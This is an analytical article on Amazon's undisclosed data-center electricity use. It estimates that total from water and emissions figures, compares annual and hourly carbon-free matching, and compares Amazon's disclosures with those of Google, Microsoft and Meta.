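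Amazon's total energy consumption is missing from the pages where it would usually appear. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary* is an index that matches the company's disclosures to common reporting standards. Its entry for GRI 302-1, the standard under which organizations report their total energy consumption, refers to eight pages of the July report. Those pages cover emissions, renewable projects and efficiency but give no total. Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary* covers only the cloud business, so a data center figure would fit there, but its energy pages don't give one.

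### Amazon already calculates a total

Amazon must know how much electricity it uses, because it needs that figure to calculate the share it matched with renewable energy, which it says was 100%. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on that claim, dated 21 May 2026, describes the calculation. Amazon adds the output of its renewable projects to the renewable electricity already in the grids it uses, then divides the sum by its total consumption. The accountants gave limited assurance on the resulting percentage, but neither they nor Amazon published the kilowatt-hour figures.

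That total would not satisfy the pledge anyway, since it combines data centers with warehouses, delivery stations, offices, Whole Foods stores and chargers for electric vans. But Amazon compiles it mainly from meters and utility bills, so separating out the data centers should not be difficult. Where Amazon can't get a reading for a data center, it estimates the electricity use from similar sites and adjusts for differences in equipment. The promised figure will probably include some of these estimates, and it would help to know what share.

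The accountants' report defines consumption to include "owned, leased, and co-located" data center infrastructure where Amazon has operational control, meaning the authority to set operating policies. If Amazon uses a narrower definition for the pledge, it will leave out sites that it already counts when it claims to run on renewable energy.

### What the PUE record shows

The closest thing Amazon has to a record of data center energy use is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which averaged 1.15 worldwide in 2024 and 1.14 in 2025. Amazon compares the 2025 figure with averages of 1.25 for public cloud companies and 1.63 for data centers that businesses run on their own premises.

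Both averages are estimates that the market research firm IDC published in January 2025, so Amazon is comparing its 2025 result with somewhat older figures for everyone else. The gap is still large. Amazon describes 1.14 as nearly 9% better than the cloud average, which understates the difference because no building can go below 1.0. For every 100 kilowatt-hours of computing, Amazon uses 14 for cooling and other overhead and the average cloud company uses 25, so Amazon's overhead is 44% lower.

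The improvement from 1.15 to 1.14 is harder to judge because Amazon rounds to two decimals. The rounded figures give a 7% cut in overhead, but the real cut could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13%.

PUE can improve while electricity use rises. For example, a fleet whose computers use 100 TWh a year at a PUE of 1.15 would use 115 TWh in total. If the computers use 122 TWh the next year and the PUE falls to 1.14, the total rises to 139 TWh, because the computers' higher use adds about 25 TWh and the lower PUE saves only 1.2 TWh.

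Amazon also has little left to gain from reducing overhead. Eliminating all of it, which would bring the ratio to a perfect 1.0, would cut its data centers' electricity use by about 12%. At the growth rate in this example, electricity use would return to its current level in about eight months.

PUE also doesn't measure the efficiency of the computers. Amazon says its Trainium3 chip delivers four times the performance of its predecessor for the same power, which matters far more to energy use than a hundredth of a point of PUE. More efficient chips can even worsen PUE. If new chips cut a hall's IT load from 100 units to 80 while overhead stays at 14, the total falls from 114 to 94, but PUE rises from 1.14 to about 1.18.

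Running servers warmer can have the opposite effect. Amazon has been raising the operating temperatures of its data centers, which saves water and cooling power. But the small fans inside servers often spin faster in warm air, and PUE counts their electricity as computing. Some of the apparent saving in overhead may therefore be electricity use that has moved into the computing category. A total in kilowatt-hours avoids this problem because it includes both computing and overhead.

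### Estimating the total from the water figures

Amazon's water total, WUE and PUE for 2025 make it possible to estimate the missing electricity total:

9.46 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour = 79 TWh of IT load

79 TWh × 1.14 = 90 TWh of electricity in all

Amazon's electricity figure equals an average draw of about 10.3 gigawatts and is about twice the 43.6 TWh that Trellis reports for Google.

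The result is approximate because the published ratio of 0.12 is rounded. The actual ratio could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125, which alone allows a total between 86 and 94 TWh. Using the July report's figure of 9.4 billion liters changes the total by less than 1%.

There is no official total to compare this with, so the best check is Amazon's location-based emissions. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company's greenhouse gases puts these at 21.82 million tons for 2025. If the data centers used 90 TWh, they caused at most 0.24 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, and less than that because the total also covers warehouses and shops. That seems too low, since the average for US grids is about 0.35 kilograms. Grids in Virginia and Oregon, where Amazon has many data centers, are cleaner than the national average, but Amazon also runs large sites in places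 with dirtier grids, such as Ohio and India.

If each kilowatt-hour produces 0.30 to 0.35 kilograms of emissions, 21.82 million tons corresponds to 62 to 73 TWh of electricity for everything Amazon operates. So 90 TWh for data centers alone is probably too high.

The shared sites, which Amazon's water total seems to include but its WUE leaves out, could explain the difference. The division above is based on the assumption that these sites use as little water per kilowatt-hour as Amazon's own buildings. If they use more, they account for more of the 9.46 billion liters, and the total corresponds to less computing.

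The table shows how much this matters, assuming that shared sites supplied a fifth of Amazon's computing power in 2025, as they did in 2024, and that the fleet's PUE was 1.14 throughout.

| Water used at shared sites (liters per kWh) | IT load (TWh) | Total electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 112 |
| 0.12, the same as Amazon's own sites | 79 | 90 |
| 0.30 | 61 | 69 |
| 0.84, the industry average Amazon cites | 36 | 41 |

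A seemingly minor difference in boundary can therefore more than halve the result. The third row fits the emissions best, and 0.30 is believable for shared sites because it is still well below the industry average that Amazon gives.

The bottom row's figure of 36 TWh for the whole fleet is unlikely, given the fleet's size. S&P Global (2026) counted more than 7.2 gigawatts of computing capacity that Amazon had built for itself by early 2026. At full load all year, that capacity would use 63 TWh. The fleet was smaller for most of 2025, and servers rarely run at full load, so these sites might have used around 40 TWh. That estimate excludes leased and shared buildings, which would add to the total.

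Based on these checks, Amazon's data centers probably used between 55 and 90 TWh in 2025, and the lower half of that range looks more likely. The range is wide for one of the world's largest electricity users, and Amazon could eliminate the uncertainty by publishing its total.

### How fast electricity use is growing

The growth rate is easier to estimate than the total, because errors that affect both years in the same way cancel out. At the sites Amazon owns and operates, water withdrawals fell by 2% in 2025. Meanwhile the water used per kilowatt-hour fell from 0.15 to 0.12 liters. If the computers had used the same amount of electricity as before, withdrawals would have dropped by 20%. They dropped by only 2% because there was more computing to cool:

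0.98 × (0.15 ÷ 0.12) = 1.225

So the IT load grew by about 22%. With the slightly better PUE, total electricity use would have grown by about 21%.

Rounding again makes the growth uncertain. It could be as low as about 13%, if the ratio went from 0.145 to 0.125, or as high as about 33%, if it went from 0.155 to 0.115. Amazon says the ratio improved by 20%. That would narrow the range if the company used unrounded figures, but the rounded figures also give exactly 20%, so the statement may add no information.

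The calculation also combines a 2% fall that excludes leased buildings with a ratio that includes them. If Amazon expanded mainly by leasing, its computing grew by more than 22%.

Still, other evidence supports a similar number. AWS revenue rose 20% in 2025. Amazon reported location-based emissions of 15.67 million tons in 2023, and the 2025 figure is 39% higher, an increase of about 18% a year. Electricity use probably grew a little faster than that, because most grids got slightly cleaner. The emissions figures also cover the whole company, including warehouses, which are unlikely to have grown as fast as data centers.

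The increase in 2026 may well be larger. Amazon added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data center capacity in the last quarter of 2025. At full load, that capacity would use 10.5 TWh in a year, but it ran for a few weeks or months at most in 2025, so nearly all of its electricity use will first appear in the 2026 figure.

### Choices that could shrink the promised figure

If use grows by 22% again, Amazon's data centers will need between 67 and 110 TWh in 2026. A first published figure below about 50 TWh would suggest that Amazon had left something out. It could do so without publishing anything false, by defining "energy use" narrowly.

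Rented space is the largest item. Leaving out only the shared sites would remove about a fifth of the computing, or 18 TWh from a total of 90. Leaving out every leased building could remove far more, since AWS leases about as much floor space as it owns, although that comparison includes offices. In buildings run by a landlord, Amazon could also count the electricity that reaches its servers but not the landlord's cooling. For shared sites with 16 TWh of IT load and a PUE of 1.4, which is plausible for an older building, that would omit about 6 TWh.

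Amazon has a fair argument for some of this, since it doesn't control a landlord's chillers. But the electricity still runs Amazon's computers, and the local grid has to supply it whoever holds the lease. Reporting owned, leased and shared sites separately would address this objection without hiding any of the electricity use.

The second choice is whether to count all electricity or only what Amazon buys. This makes almost no difference now. Amazon's rooftop solar panels, which are on warehouses and shops, produce 454,000 megawatt-hours a year, less than half a terawatt-hour. The choice would matter if Amazon began to run data centers on its own power plants.

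Natural gas is the likeliest fuel for such plants, because a developer can often build a gas plant sooner than it can get a large new grid connection. A one-gigawatt plant running all year would generate 8.8 TWh, about a tenth of the higher estimate for Amazon's entire fleet, and burn gas containing roughly twice as much energy. Depending on the definition, Amazon could report the energy use of the data center it supplied in three ways:

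- zero, if the figure covers only electricity from the grid
- 8.8 TWh, if it covers all the electricity the data center uses
- about 17.5 TWh, if it covers the fuel burned to make that electricity

The middle option is the most useful for comparing data centers. The fuel matters more for air pollution and climate, so Amazon should ideally publish it too, on a separate line.

This would apply to the gas plant reported at Pecos, Texas, if Amazon is its customer. The state air permit should settle part of the question, because it names the company responsible for the equipment. If that company is Amazon, the gas counts as Amazon's own fuel. If a developer holds the permit and sells the power to Amazon, the power counts as purchased electricity, even if it never passes through the public grid. If Amazon has no contract with the plant, the plant is irrelevant to the pledge. The permit can't show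 how much energy the site will use, because it only limits emissions, and the plant may run well below that limit.

Amazon's carbon report can be used as a rough check for plants of this kind that the company runs itself. Their emissions would count as fossil fuel emissions from its direct operations, which rose from 14.80 million tons in 2024 to 15.00 million in 2025. An efficient one-gigawatt gas plant running all year emits about 3 million tons, so Amazon did not start running anything on that scale in 2025 unless large cuts in delivery fleet emissions offset the increase. If the category rose by several million tons in a later year without a matching rise in the published energy figure, that would be a reason to ask what the figure excludes.

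## How the carbon-free percentage is calculated

Amazon's pledge also covers the share of its energy that comes from carbon-free sources. The same data center can score 100% under one calculation method and 50% under another, and Amazon hasn't said which it will use.

In its July sustainability report, Amazon had already promised to eventually publish the percentage of carbon-free energy "used to power our operations". That percentage would cover the whole company, so a separate figure for data centers would be new. Even in its separate summary for AWS, Amazon gives only the company-wide renewable share. It doesn't report AWS's emissions separately either, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*.

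### From meter readings to a percentage

So far Amazon has explained only how it calculates its renewable share. It adds the output of its projects to the renewable electricity already in the grid, then divides the sum by its total electricity use. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) uses calendar-year totals for all three amounts.

Amazon first counts the output of its projects, mostly wind and solar farms that sell it power under long-term contracts. That power mixes with other power on the grid, so Amazon tracks it with certificates. A renewable plant earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour (1,000 kilowatt-hours) it generates. To claim that megawatt-hour, Amazon retires the certificate so nobody else can use it.

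Companies can also buy unbundled certificates, which are sold separately from the electricity. Ernst & Young notes that Amazon buys them when its projects generate less than forecast. They are weaker evidence of a climate benefit, because the plant that generated the electricity may have been running for years and would have kept running anyway. Amazon doesn't publish how many it uses.

The number of extra certificates could be large. Amazon's methodology allows them "in line with the expected generation of the projects we have contracted", which might include wind farms that have not been built yet. Projects take two to three years to go from contract to operation, and the expected yearly output of Amazon's portfolio rose from 91 TWh in January 2025 to 131 TWh a year later, so many of its projects were probably still unfinished in 2025.

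The last step is to add the renewable electricity that every customer on the local grid receives. Suppose a data center uses 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) on a grid that is 20% renewable. Amazon can count 40 MWh from the grid, so it needs 160 MWh from its projects to reach 100%.

This step risks double counting. A wind farm still appears in the grid's average mix even when another company has bought its certificates. A "residual mix" solves this by leaving out electricity that someone has already claimed, but Ernst & Young notes that no complete residual mix exists for the United States. Two companies may therefore count the same American wind or solar power.

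A carbon-free percentage also includes nuclear power, which makes a high percentage easier to reach. If nuclear plants supplied another 20% of the grid in the example, Amazon would need to buy only 120 MWh. Amazon also has its own nuclear contracts. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) describes a 20-year agreement for 1,920 megawatts with Talen Energy, which runs the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At full output, that is almost 17 TWh a year, or between 19% and 31% of what Amazon's data centers probably used in 2025. Counting nuclear power is reasonable because it produces no direct emissions, but the new percentage won't be comparable with the old renewable one.

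### Annual and hourly matching

Amazon uses annual matching, which compares the carbon-free electricity it buys in a year with the electricity it uses that year, so solar power from a June afternoon can offset electricity that a data center uses on a December night. Hourly matching makes this comparison separately for each hour and counts the smaller of the two amounts. The hourly-matched percentage is the sum of those amounts over the year divided by total electricity use.

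If a data center uses 100 MWh by day and 100 MWh by night, and its owner buys 200 MWh of solar power, its score under annual matching is 200 ÷ 200, or 100%. Under hourly matching, only 100 MWh of the solar power can count, because the site uses no more than that by day and solar panels produce nothing at night. The score is then at most 100 ÷ 200, or 50%, and could be lower because solar output is low in the early morning and late afternoon.

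The percentage also depends on which power plants a company may count. Under a strict rule, it may count only plants on the same grid as the data center.

| Method | MWh that count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | 200 | 100% |
| Hourly, solar farm on the same grid | up to 100 | up to 50% |
| Hourly, same grid, with a battery that loses 10% of what it stores | up to 190 | up to 95% |
| Hourly, solar farm on a different grid | 0 | 0% |

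These scores leave out the clean electricity already in the grid. If the grid were 20% carbon-free at night, the second score would rise to at most 60%.

Amazon would probably score well below 100% under hourly, same-grid matching. Its data centers run day and night, while solar makes up more than 55% of its large clean energy projects, according to S&P Global, and only 15 of its solar projects had batteries at the end of 2025. Its data centers and clean energy projects are also poorly matched by location. About 86% of the computing capacity Amazon has built for itself is in the United States, but only about 60% of its wind and solar capacity is. Texas has about 35% of that U.S. wind and solar capacity, and most of the state is on a separate grid with few connections to the rest of the country, so solar power there does little for a data center in Virginia.

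Nobody outside Amazon can calculate its actual carbon-free percentage, because that would take hourly data for every site. But Google publishes an hourly figure, so a company of Amazon's size can publish one.

### How Amazon could claim 100% while its emissions rose

Amazon reports that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy in 2025, for the third year in a row. The share was 90% in 2022, according to Ernst & Young (2023). The 2022 edition of Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* has the same basic formula, so the increase doesn't seem to come from a new definition.

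For 2022, Amazon called the electricity "attributable to" renewable sources. For 2025 it wrote "matched by", which is more accurate because the power Amazon buys is often not the power it uses. The 2024 New York Times article *Amazon Says It Reached a Climate Goal Seven Years Early* cites critics who found the claim potentially misleading for this reason.

Amazon's carbon footprint meanwhile rose 16% in 2025. Most of the increase had nothing to do with the electricity it bought.

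| Emissions (million metric tons) | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operations, such as delivery vans | 15.13 | 15.37 | 0.24 |
| Purchased electricity | 2.80 | 3.74 | 0.94 |
| Supply chain and other indirect sources | 51.62 | 61.74 | 10.12 |
| Total | 69.55 | 80.85 | 11.30 |

About 90% of the increase came from the supply chain. Nearly half of it, 5.14 million tons, came from capital goods, which include buildings and equipment. In Semafor's *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*, Kara Hurst called data center construction materials a big problem. Buying renewable electricity for a finished data center doesn't reduce the emissions from making the concrete and steel used to build it.

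The 3.74 million tons from purchased electricity are harder to explain. Amazon's headline carbon figures include credit for its renewable energy purchases, so one might expect this number to be zero if Amazon matched all its electricity with renewable energy.

The likely reason is that Amazon treats the grid's own renewable power differently in the two calculations. In the example of 200 MWh on a grid that is 20% renewable, Amazon retires 160 certificates and counts the other 40 MWh as the grid's renewable share to reach 100%. In its carbon accounts, Amazon has to apply an average emissions rate for the grid to those 40 MWh because they have no certificates. At 0.35 tons per MWh, they add 14 tons. Without any purchases, the site would have reported 70 tons, so a fifth of its emissions remain despite the score of 100%.

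Without credit for carbon-free energy purchases, Amazon's electricity caused 21.82 million tons of emissions in 2025. The credit lowers that to 3.74 million tons, or 17% of the total, compared with 18% in 2023. Amazon's purchases therefore kept pace with its electricity use, but the part they don't cover also grew. Certificates from other countries may also affect the results. Ernst & Young notes that Amazon calculates the percentage globally and sometimes buys renewable energy in places other than where it uses electricity. Carbon accounting rules are stricter and generally require certificates from the market where the electricity is used, though the whole United States usually counts as one market.

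Amazon relies partly on conventional power plants. S&P Global sees the rise in Amazon's electricity emissions as a sign of this, but Amazon also relied on such plants in the years when its reported electricity emissions fell. Without credit for its carbon-free energy purchases, Amazon's total footprint for 2025 would be about 99 million tons instead of 81 million.

### The November 2026 carbon-intensity goal

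On 17 November 2026, Amazon set a goal of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026) defines carbon intensity as emissions per megawatt-hour used. The goal follows the International Energy Agency's pathway to net-zero emissions by 2050 and covers all of Amazon's operations.

Clancy (2026) reported in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* that Amazon did not disclose its 2019 starting point. Chris Roe, Amazon's director of worldwide carbon, told Clancy that the company would report the new measure every year but was still working out how. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that assesses climate plans, objected that the goal doesn't require a cut in total emissions.

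It may not require any further cut in intensity either. Joshi (2026), in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy*, estimates that Amazon had already met the target in 2021. Joshi had to make assumptions about Amazon's electricity use, but its published emissions allow a rough check. Emissions from purchased electricity fell from 5.50 million tons in 2019 to 3.74 million in 2025. For emissions per megawatt-hour to have fallen by 65%, electricity use must have grown by this factor:

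(3.74 ÷ 5.50) ÷ 0.35 = 1.94

So Amazon has already met its 2030 goal if it used about twice as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, which it almost certainly did. Its revenue rose 156% over those years. Its emissions before credit for purchases have recently grown 18% a year, and if its electricity use had grown at that rate since 2019, it would have multiplied by 2.7. The 2021 date is less certain, because electricity use would have had to more than double in two years.

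This check credits Amazon for its renewable purchases, as Joshi's estimate must also do. Without that credit, a 65% cut would be very hard to achieve, because it would depend on how quickly the local grids got cleaner. Amazon should publish the 2019 figure and state whether purchases count.

Joshi suspects that the weak target leaves room for new gas plants. If Amazon used seven times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, which would take growth of about 22% a year from now on, the goal would allow emissions of 0.35 × 5.50 × 7, or about 13.5 million tons. That is nearly 10 million tons more than in 2025, enough for three one-gigawatt gas plants running all year. The target would therefore leave room for new gas plants, whether or not Amazon set it with them in mind.

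The goal also suggests that the promised carbon-free percentage could be below 100%. Amazon's goal of matching all its electricity ran only until 2025, and its new goal doesn't require full matching. Suppose 60% of its electricity in 2019 was neither carbon-free nor covered by purchases. If such electricity kept emitting the same amount of carbon per kilowatt-hour, a 65% cut would reduce its share to 21%, and Amazon could meet the goal with a carbon-free share of 79%.

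If Amazon switched from annual to hourly matching and its reported percentage fell from 100% to 70%, the drop wouldn't necessarily be bad news. Readers would learn more about Amazon's electricity from the hourly figure than they do from the annual one.

### The dispute over accounting rules

Most large companies count their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of standards from the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. The dispute is about how much credit a company should get for clean power that it buys at a different time or place from when or where it uses electricity.

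The case for hourly matching is that a data center running at night needs power plants that run at night, which buying more solar power doesn't provide. If the grid already has plenty of solar power at midday, buying more may even displace some of it. To get a good hourly score, a company has to pay for wind, batteries or nuclear power on the grid where its data centers are, in the hours when clean electricity is scarce. An hourly score is also closer to what people living near a gas plant in Virginia want to know.

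Amazon would rather count the emissions a project avoids. In Amazon Science's *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters*, the company objects that the current rules count a megawatt-hour of renewable energy the same however dirty the grid it feeds. A solar farm in India mostly displaces coal, while one in Sweden joins a grid that already runs largely on hydropower and nuclear power. In June 2026 Amazon wrote that its projects in India could avoid 55 times as much carbon as the same capacity in Sweden. This is a strong argument for building in India if the aim is to cut the most emissions for the money.

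Amazon's own portfolio is only partly consistent with the argument. Amazon lists 1,907 megawatts of wind and solar capacity in India, under 5% of its total, compared with 986 in Sweden and 3,922 in Spain. It plans to invest $7 billion in Indian renewable energy by 2030, which would raise India's share.

The main difficulty is that no meter can measure avoided emissions, so someone has to estimate which plant would otherwise have run and whether the solar farm would have gone ahead without Amazon's money. A company could also use credit from India to offset a growing gas-powered load in Ohio, where the air would be no cleaner. Day told Clancy that Amazon had used its influence to push for looser accounting rules.

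Hourly matching has a weakness too, because it can reward a company for buying power from existing plants. The Susquehanna contract would raise Amazon's score in every hour the plant runs, even though the plant was generating carbon-free power long before Amazon signed. The contract may leave other customers on that grid with a dirtier mix. Amazon argues that long-term contracts keep nuclear plants from closing. That is a good reason to sign one with a plant that is losing money, but a weaker reason if the plant is profitable.

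The two approaches measure different things, and Amazon could publish both results. But avoided emissions are measured in tons, so they can't produce the percentage Amazon has promised. Hourly matching on the same grid is the better method for calculating that percentage, because it comes closest to describing the electricity a data center actually uses.

The protocol's electricity rules are under revision, and Amazon wrote in July 2026 that it was still pressing for changes through the Emissions First Partnership, a group it founded with General Motors, Intel, Meta and Rivian. Amazon's accounts for 2025 follow the existing guidance, which permits annual matching, so the first percentage under the pledge will probably use annual matching too. If Amazon later changes the method, the percentage could drop sharply even if its power supply stays the same. Amazon would need to publish at least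 one year's figure under both methods to show the difference.

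## Comparing Amazon with Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta already publish their electricity use, while Amazon has only promised to do so. The four companies hold about two-thirds of the data center power capacity of the 15 largest operators, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

Microsoft's figures in the table below come mainly from its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026), and Google's water consumption comes from Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Meta's detailed figures are for 2024 and come from its *Environmental Data Index* (2025). Its 2025 amounts are the 2024 figures adjusted by the percentage changes that Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, cited from Meta's November report.

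| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reporting year | Calendar 2025 | Calendar 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | Calendar 2025 |
| Totals cover | Data centers | Whole company | Whole company | Whole company, with data centers listed separately |
| Electricity (TWh) | Not published | 43.6 | 37.0 | 18.4 in 2024 (data centers 18.1), about 24.9 in 2025 |
| Water withdrawn (billion liters) | 9.4 | 37.5 in 2024 | 13.3 | 5.6 in 2024 (data centers 4.1) |
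| Water consumed (billion liters) | Not published | 41.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 in 2024 (data centers 3.0), about 3.0 in 2025 |
| PUE | 1.14 | About 1.09 | None in its fact sheet | 1.08 in 2024 |
| WUE (liters per kWh) | 0.12 | No companywide figure | 0.27 | 0.19 in 2024 |
| Most local figures | Water for some US states | Water by data center location | Electricity and water by metropolitan area | Electricity and water by site |
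| Leased sites | In the water total | Not split out in the headline total | In the totals, not in the local figures | In the totals, as one line |
| Assurance | Amazon says its water data is assured | Limited, for selected figures | Limited, for the totals | Limited, for selected figures |
| First annual water total | 2025 | 2020 or earlier | 2020 or earlier | 2020 or earlier |

Google reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its overhead energy is 83% below the industry average. If that average is a PUE of about 1.54, Google's PUE is an estimated 1.09.

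### Putting the figures on the same basis

Amazon's water total covers only data centers, while Google's and Microsoft's also include offices. Meta publishes both kinds of total, so its figures show how much difference offices make. In 2024, offices used 2% of Meta's electricity. They accounted for 26% of its water withdrawals but only 5% of its water consumption, because most water used in offices goes down the drain. A companywide total is therefore a reasonable estimate of the data center total for electricity or water consumption, but can be considerably too high for water withdrawals.

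Reporting years matter too, because these companies are growing fast. Microsoft's electricity use rose 24% in fiscal 2025, half of which fell in calendar 2024. If it kept growing at that rate, Microsoft used about 41 TWh in calendar 2025. That is close to Google's total, which is 18% higher than Microsoft's published figure for fiscal 2025.

Leased data centers are a bigger problem. Microsoft's own data centers used 15.9 TWh, only 43% of the company's electricity, and leased ones probably used most of the rest. Leased sites used 17% of Meta's data center electricity and 21% of its data center water. They withdrew 0.29 liters per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.22 at the sites Meta owns. This supports the earlier guess that the shared sites Amazon uses need more water than its own buildings do.

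Meta also reports, in a footnote to its index, that building its data centers took another 1,019 million liters of water in 2024, which it leaves out of its totals. That is a quarter of what its working data centers withdrew. Amazon is building on a larger scale, so its construction sites may well use more.

The rivals' reports also help estimate Amazon's unpublished electricity total. Before any credit for renewable purchases, electricity caused about 0.32 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour at both Microsoft and Meta. At that rate, Amazon's 21.82 million tons would correspond to about 67 TWh for the whole company. Its data centers would have used somewhat less, but probably still more than all of Google. This estimate assumes that Amazon's local grids are about as clean as Microsoft's and Meta's, which is likely but not certain.

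### Why Microsoft's water figures don't fit together

When Amazon released its water total in June, Trellis compared it with two figures for Microsoft: withdrawals of about 2.7 billion gallons and a WUE of 0.27. Dividing one by the other should give Microsoft's IT load:

2.7 billion gallons = 10.2 billion liters

10.2 billion liters ÷ 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour = 38 TWh

Microsoft reports 37.0 TWh for the whole company, including cooling, offices and labs, so its computers alone can't have used 38 TWh.

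The two figures are also from different years. The 2.7 billion gallons are for 2024, and the ratio is for fiscal 2025. Microsoft has since published its withdrawals for fiscal 2025, and using them makes the mismatch worse:

13.27 billion liters ÷ 0.27 = 49 TWh

So the computers would have used a third more electricity than the entire company. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's ratio counts water consumption, not withdrawal:

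8.17 billion liters ÷ 0.27 = 30 TWh

That leaves about 7 TWh for cooling, electrical losses and offices, which is plausible. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it may come from how Microsoft estimates its water use. Most of its sites have no meter on the water they discharge, and where the company has no reading, it estimates consumption from water efficiency ratios.

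The data centers Microsoft owns provide a second check. They withdrew 4,717 million liters of water and used 15.9 TWh of total electricity, or 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour. Dividing by the electricity used by IT equipment alone would give a higher ratio, so 0.27 is too low to be the withdrawal ratio at these sites.

Meta also seems to use water consumption, rather than withdrawals, to calculate its published WUE of 0.19 liters per kWh. Its data centers consumed 2,974 million liters in 2024, and with a PUE of 1.08, their IT equipment used about 16.7 TWh. Dividing consumption by IT energy use gives a WUE of 0.18, while using withdrawals gives 0.25.

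Readers can check Amazon's first energy figure against the company's water total and ratios in the same way. If they are inconsistent, at least one of the figures covers a different set of buildings.

### Whether Amazon is seven times more efficient

Amazon claims to be over seven times more water-efficient than the industry, comparing its own 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour with an industry average of 0.84. The average started as an estimate by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Latitude Media traces that estimate to International Energy Agency data on data centers' worldwide water and electricity use.

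Amazon reached 0.84 by converting the estimate from water consumption to withdrawal, assuming that data centers evaporate two-thirds of the water they withdraw. Reversing the conversion gives a consumption figure of 0.84 × 2/3, or 0.56.

The conversion is reasonable because it puts both figures on the same basis. Without it, the comparison is between 0.12 and 0.56, and Amazon is still almost five times better than the average.

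The average is also a weak benchmark because it is a broad estimate for a whole industry, including operators much smaller than Amazon. De Vries-Gao also warns in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* that companies often disclose too little for anyone to work out how their data centers perform overall. Amazon is one of them, as it publishes no electricity total.

Comparing Amazon with companies of its own kind is more informative. The last column below estimates every ratio the way Amazon does, from withdrawals.

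| Company | Published WUE | Liters withdrawn per kWh of IT load |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Meta, 2024 | 0.19 | About 0.25 |
| Microsoft, owned sites, fiscal 2025 | 0.27 | About 0.34 |
| Google, 2025 | None | About 1.25 |

The Microsoft estimate assumes a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15. The Google estimate assumes that Google consumed about 82% of the water it withdrew in 2025, the same share as in 2024, and it includes a small amount of water used in offices.

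Amazon is about twice as water-efficient as Meta, almost three times as efficient as Microsoft and roughly ten times as efficient as Google. Its lead over Meta and Microsoft is larger than the published ratios show, because Amazon uses the stricter measure. The "seven times" figure compares Amazon with an estimated average, which two of its three main competitors also beat by a wide margin.

### The disputed Google figure

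In June Amazon also published a chart that compared its ratio with Google's. *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* (Hale, 2026) gives Google's figure as 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour. Oladimeji objected that the chart compared all of Amazon's facilities with only Google's AI-focused data centers. BGR's *Amazon's Data Centers Reportedly Used Over 2.5 Billion Gallons Of Water* similarly interprets the number as covering only the data centers that run Gemini, Google's AI model.

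The figure of 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour probably comes from a study of Gemini. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google estimated that a typical text prompt consumes 0.26 milliliters of water and 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, of which about 0.22 watt-hours went to the computers. Dividing the water by 0.22 gives 1.18 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is within rounding of 1.15.

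But the figure is close to the one calculated from Google's companywide totals. Google consumed 41.3 billion liters of water and used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025. With a PUE of about 1.09, that is 1.03 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT load, or about 1.25 if measured by water withdrawn instead of consumed. Amazon should have labeled the figure more clearly, but using a fleetwide figure would not have changed the comparison much.

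Google doesn't publish a companywide WUE because, it argues, a global average hides its practice of choosing cooling systems according to local water risk. It says it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local source is at high risk. This is a fair point about averages, since taking a liter from a full river does less harm than taking one from a shrinking aquifer. The argument would be more convincing if Google also published the average, which readers can already estimate from its totals.

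Amazon draws a smaller share of its water from stressed areas than at least two of its rivals. Areas of high or extremely high water stress supplied 22% of Amazon's withdrawals in 2025, compared with 30% of Meta's in 2024 and 50% of Microsoft's in fiscal 2025, although the Meta and Microsoft figures include offices.

### What Meta's figures show about power plants

Meta's index includes the water that power plants evaporate to supply its electricity. Meta estimated this at 72.2 billion liters for 2024, 24 times what its data centers consumed directly. In 2025 the estimate rose 37% and direct consumption fell 4%, bringing the ratio to more than 30.

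The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, agrees that indirect water use is typically much larger than direct use and that companies often leave it out. In Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026), however, its co-founder Peter Gleick said holding companies accountable for indirect use was "probably not totally fair", though he called it a legitimate question.

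Meta also publishes an estimate that accounts for its renewable energy purchases. For 2024, this lower estimate was 5.1 billion liters, still more than the water Meta consumed on site.

Including the water that power plants evaporate could also put Meta ahead of Amazon. For every kilowatt-hour of computing, Meta withdraws about 0.13 liters more water on site than Amazon. But it needs 0.06 kilowatt-hours less from the grid, because it uses 0.08 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overhead and Amazon uses 0.14. If power plants evaporate more than about 2 liters per kilowatt-hour, Meta uses less water overall. Meta's own estimate works out at 3.9 liters per kilowatt-hour before accounting for its renewable energy purchases, and at that rate it would use slightly less water than Amazon.

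Meta's estimate may not apply to the grids that supply Amazon, and de Vries-Gao cautions that nobody knows whether Meta's ratio of indirect to direct water is typical. Google's overhead is about 0.05 kilowatt-hours lower than Amazon's, but at Meta's rate that saves only 0.2 liters, which doesn't offset the more than 1 liter of extra water Google uses on site.

### Figures for individual locations

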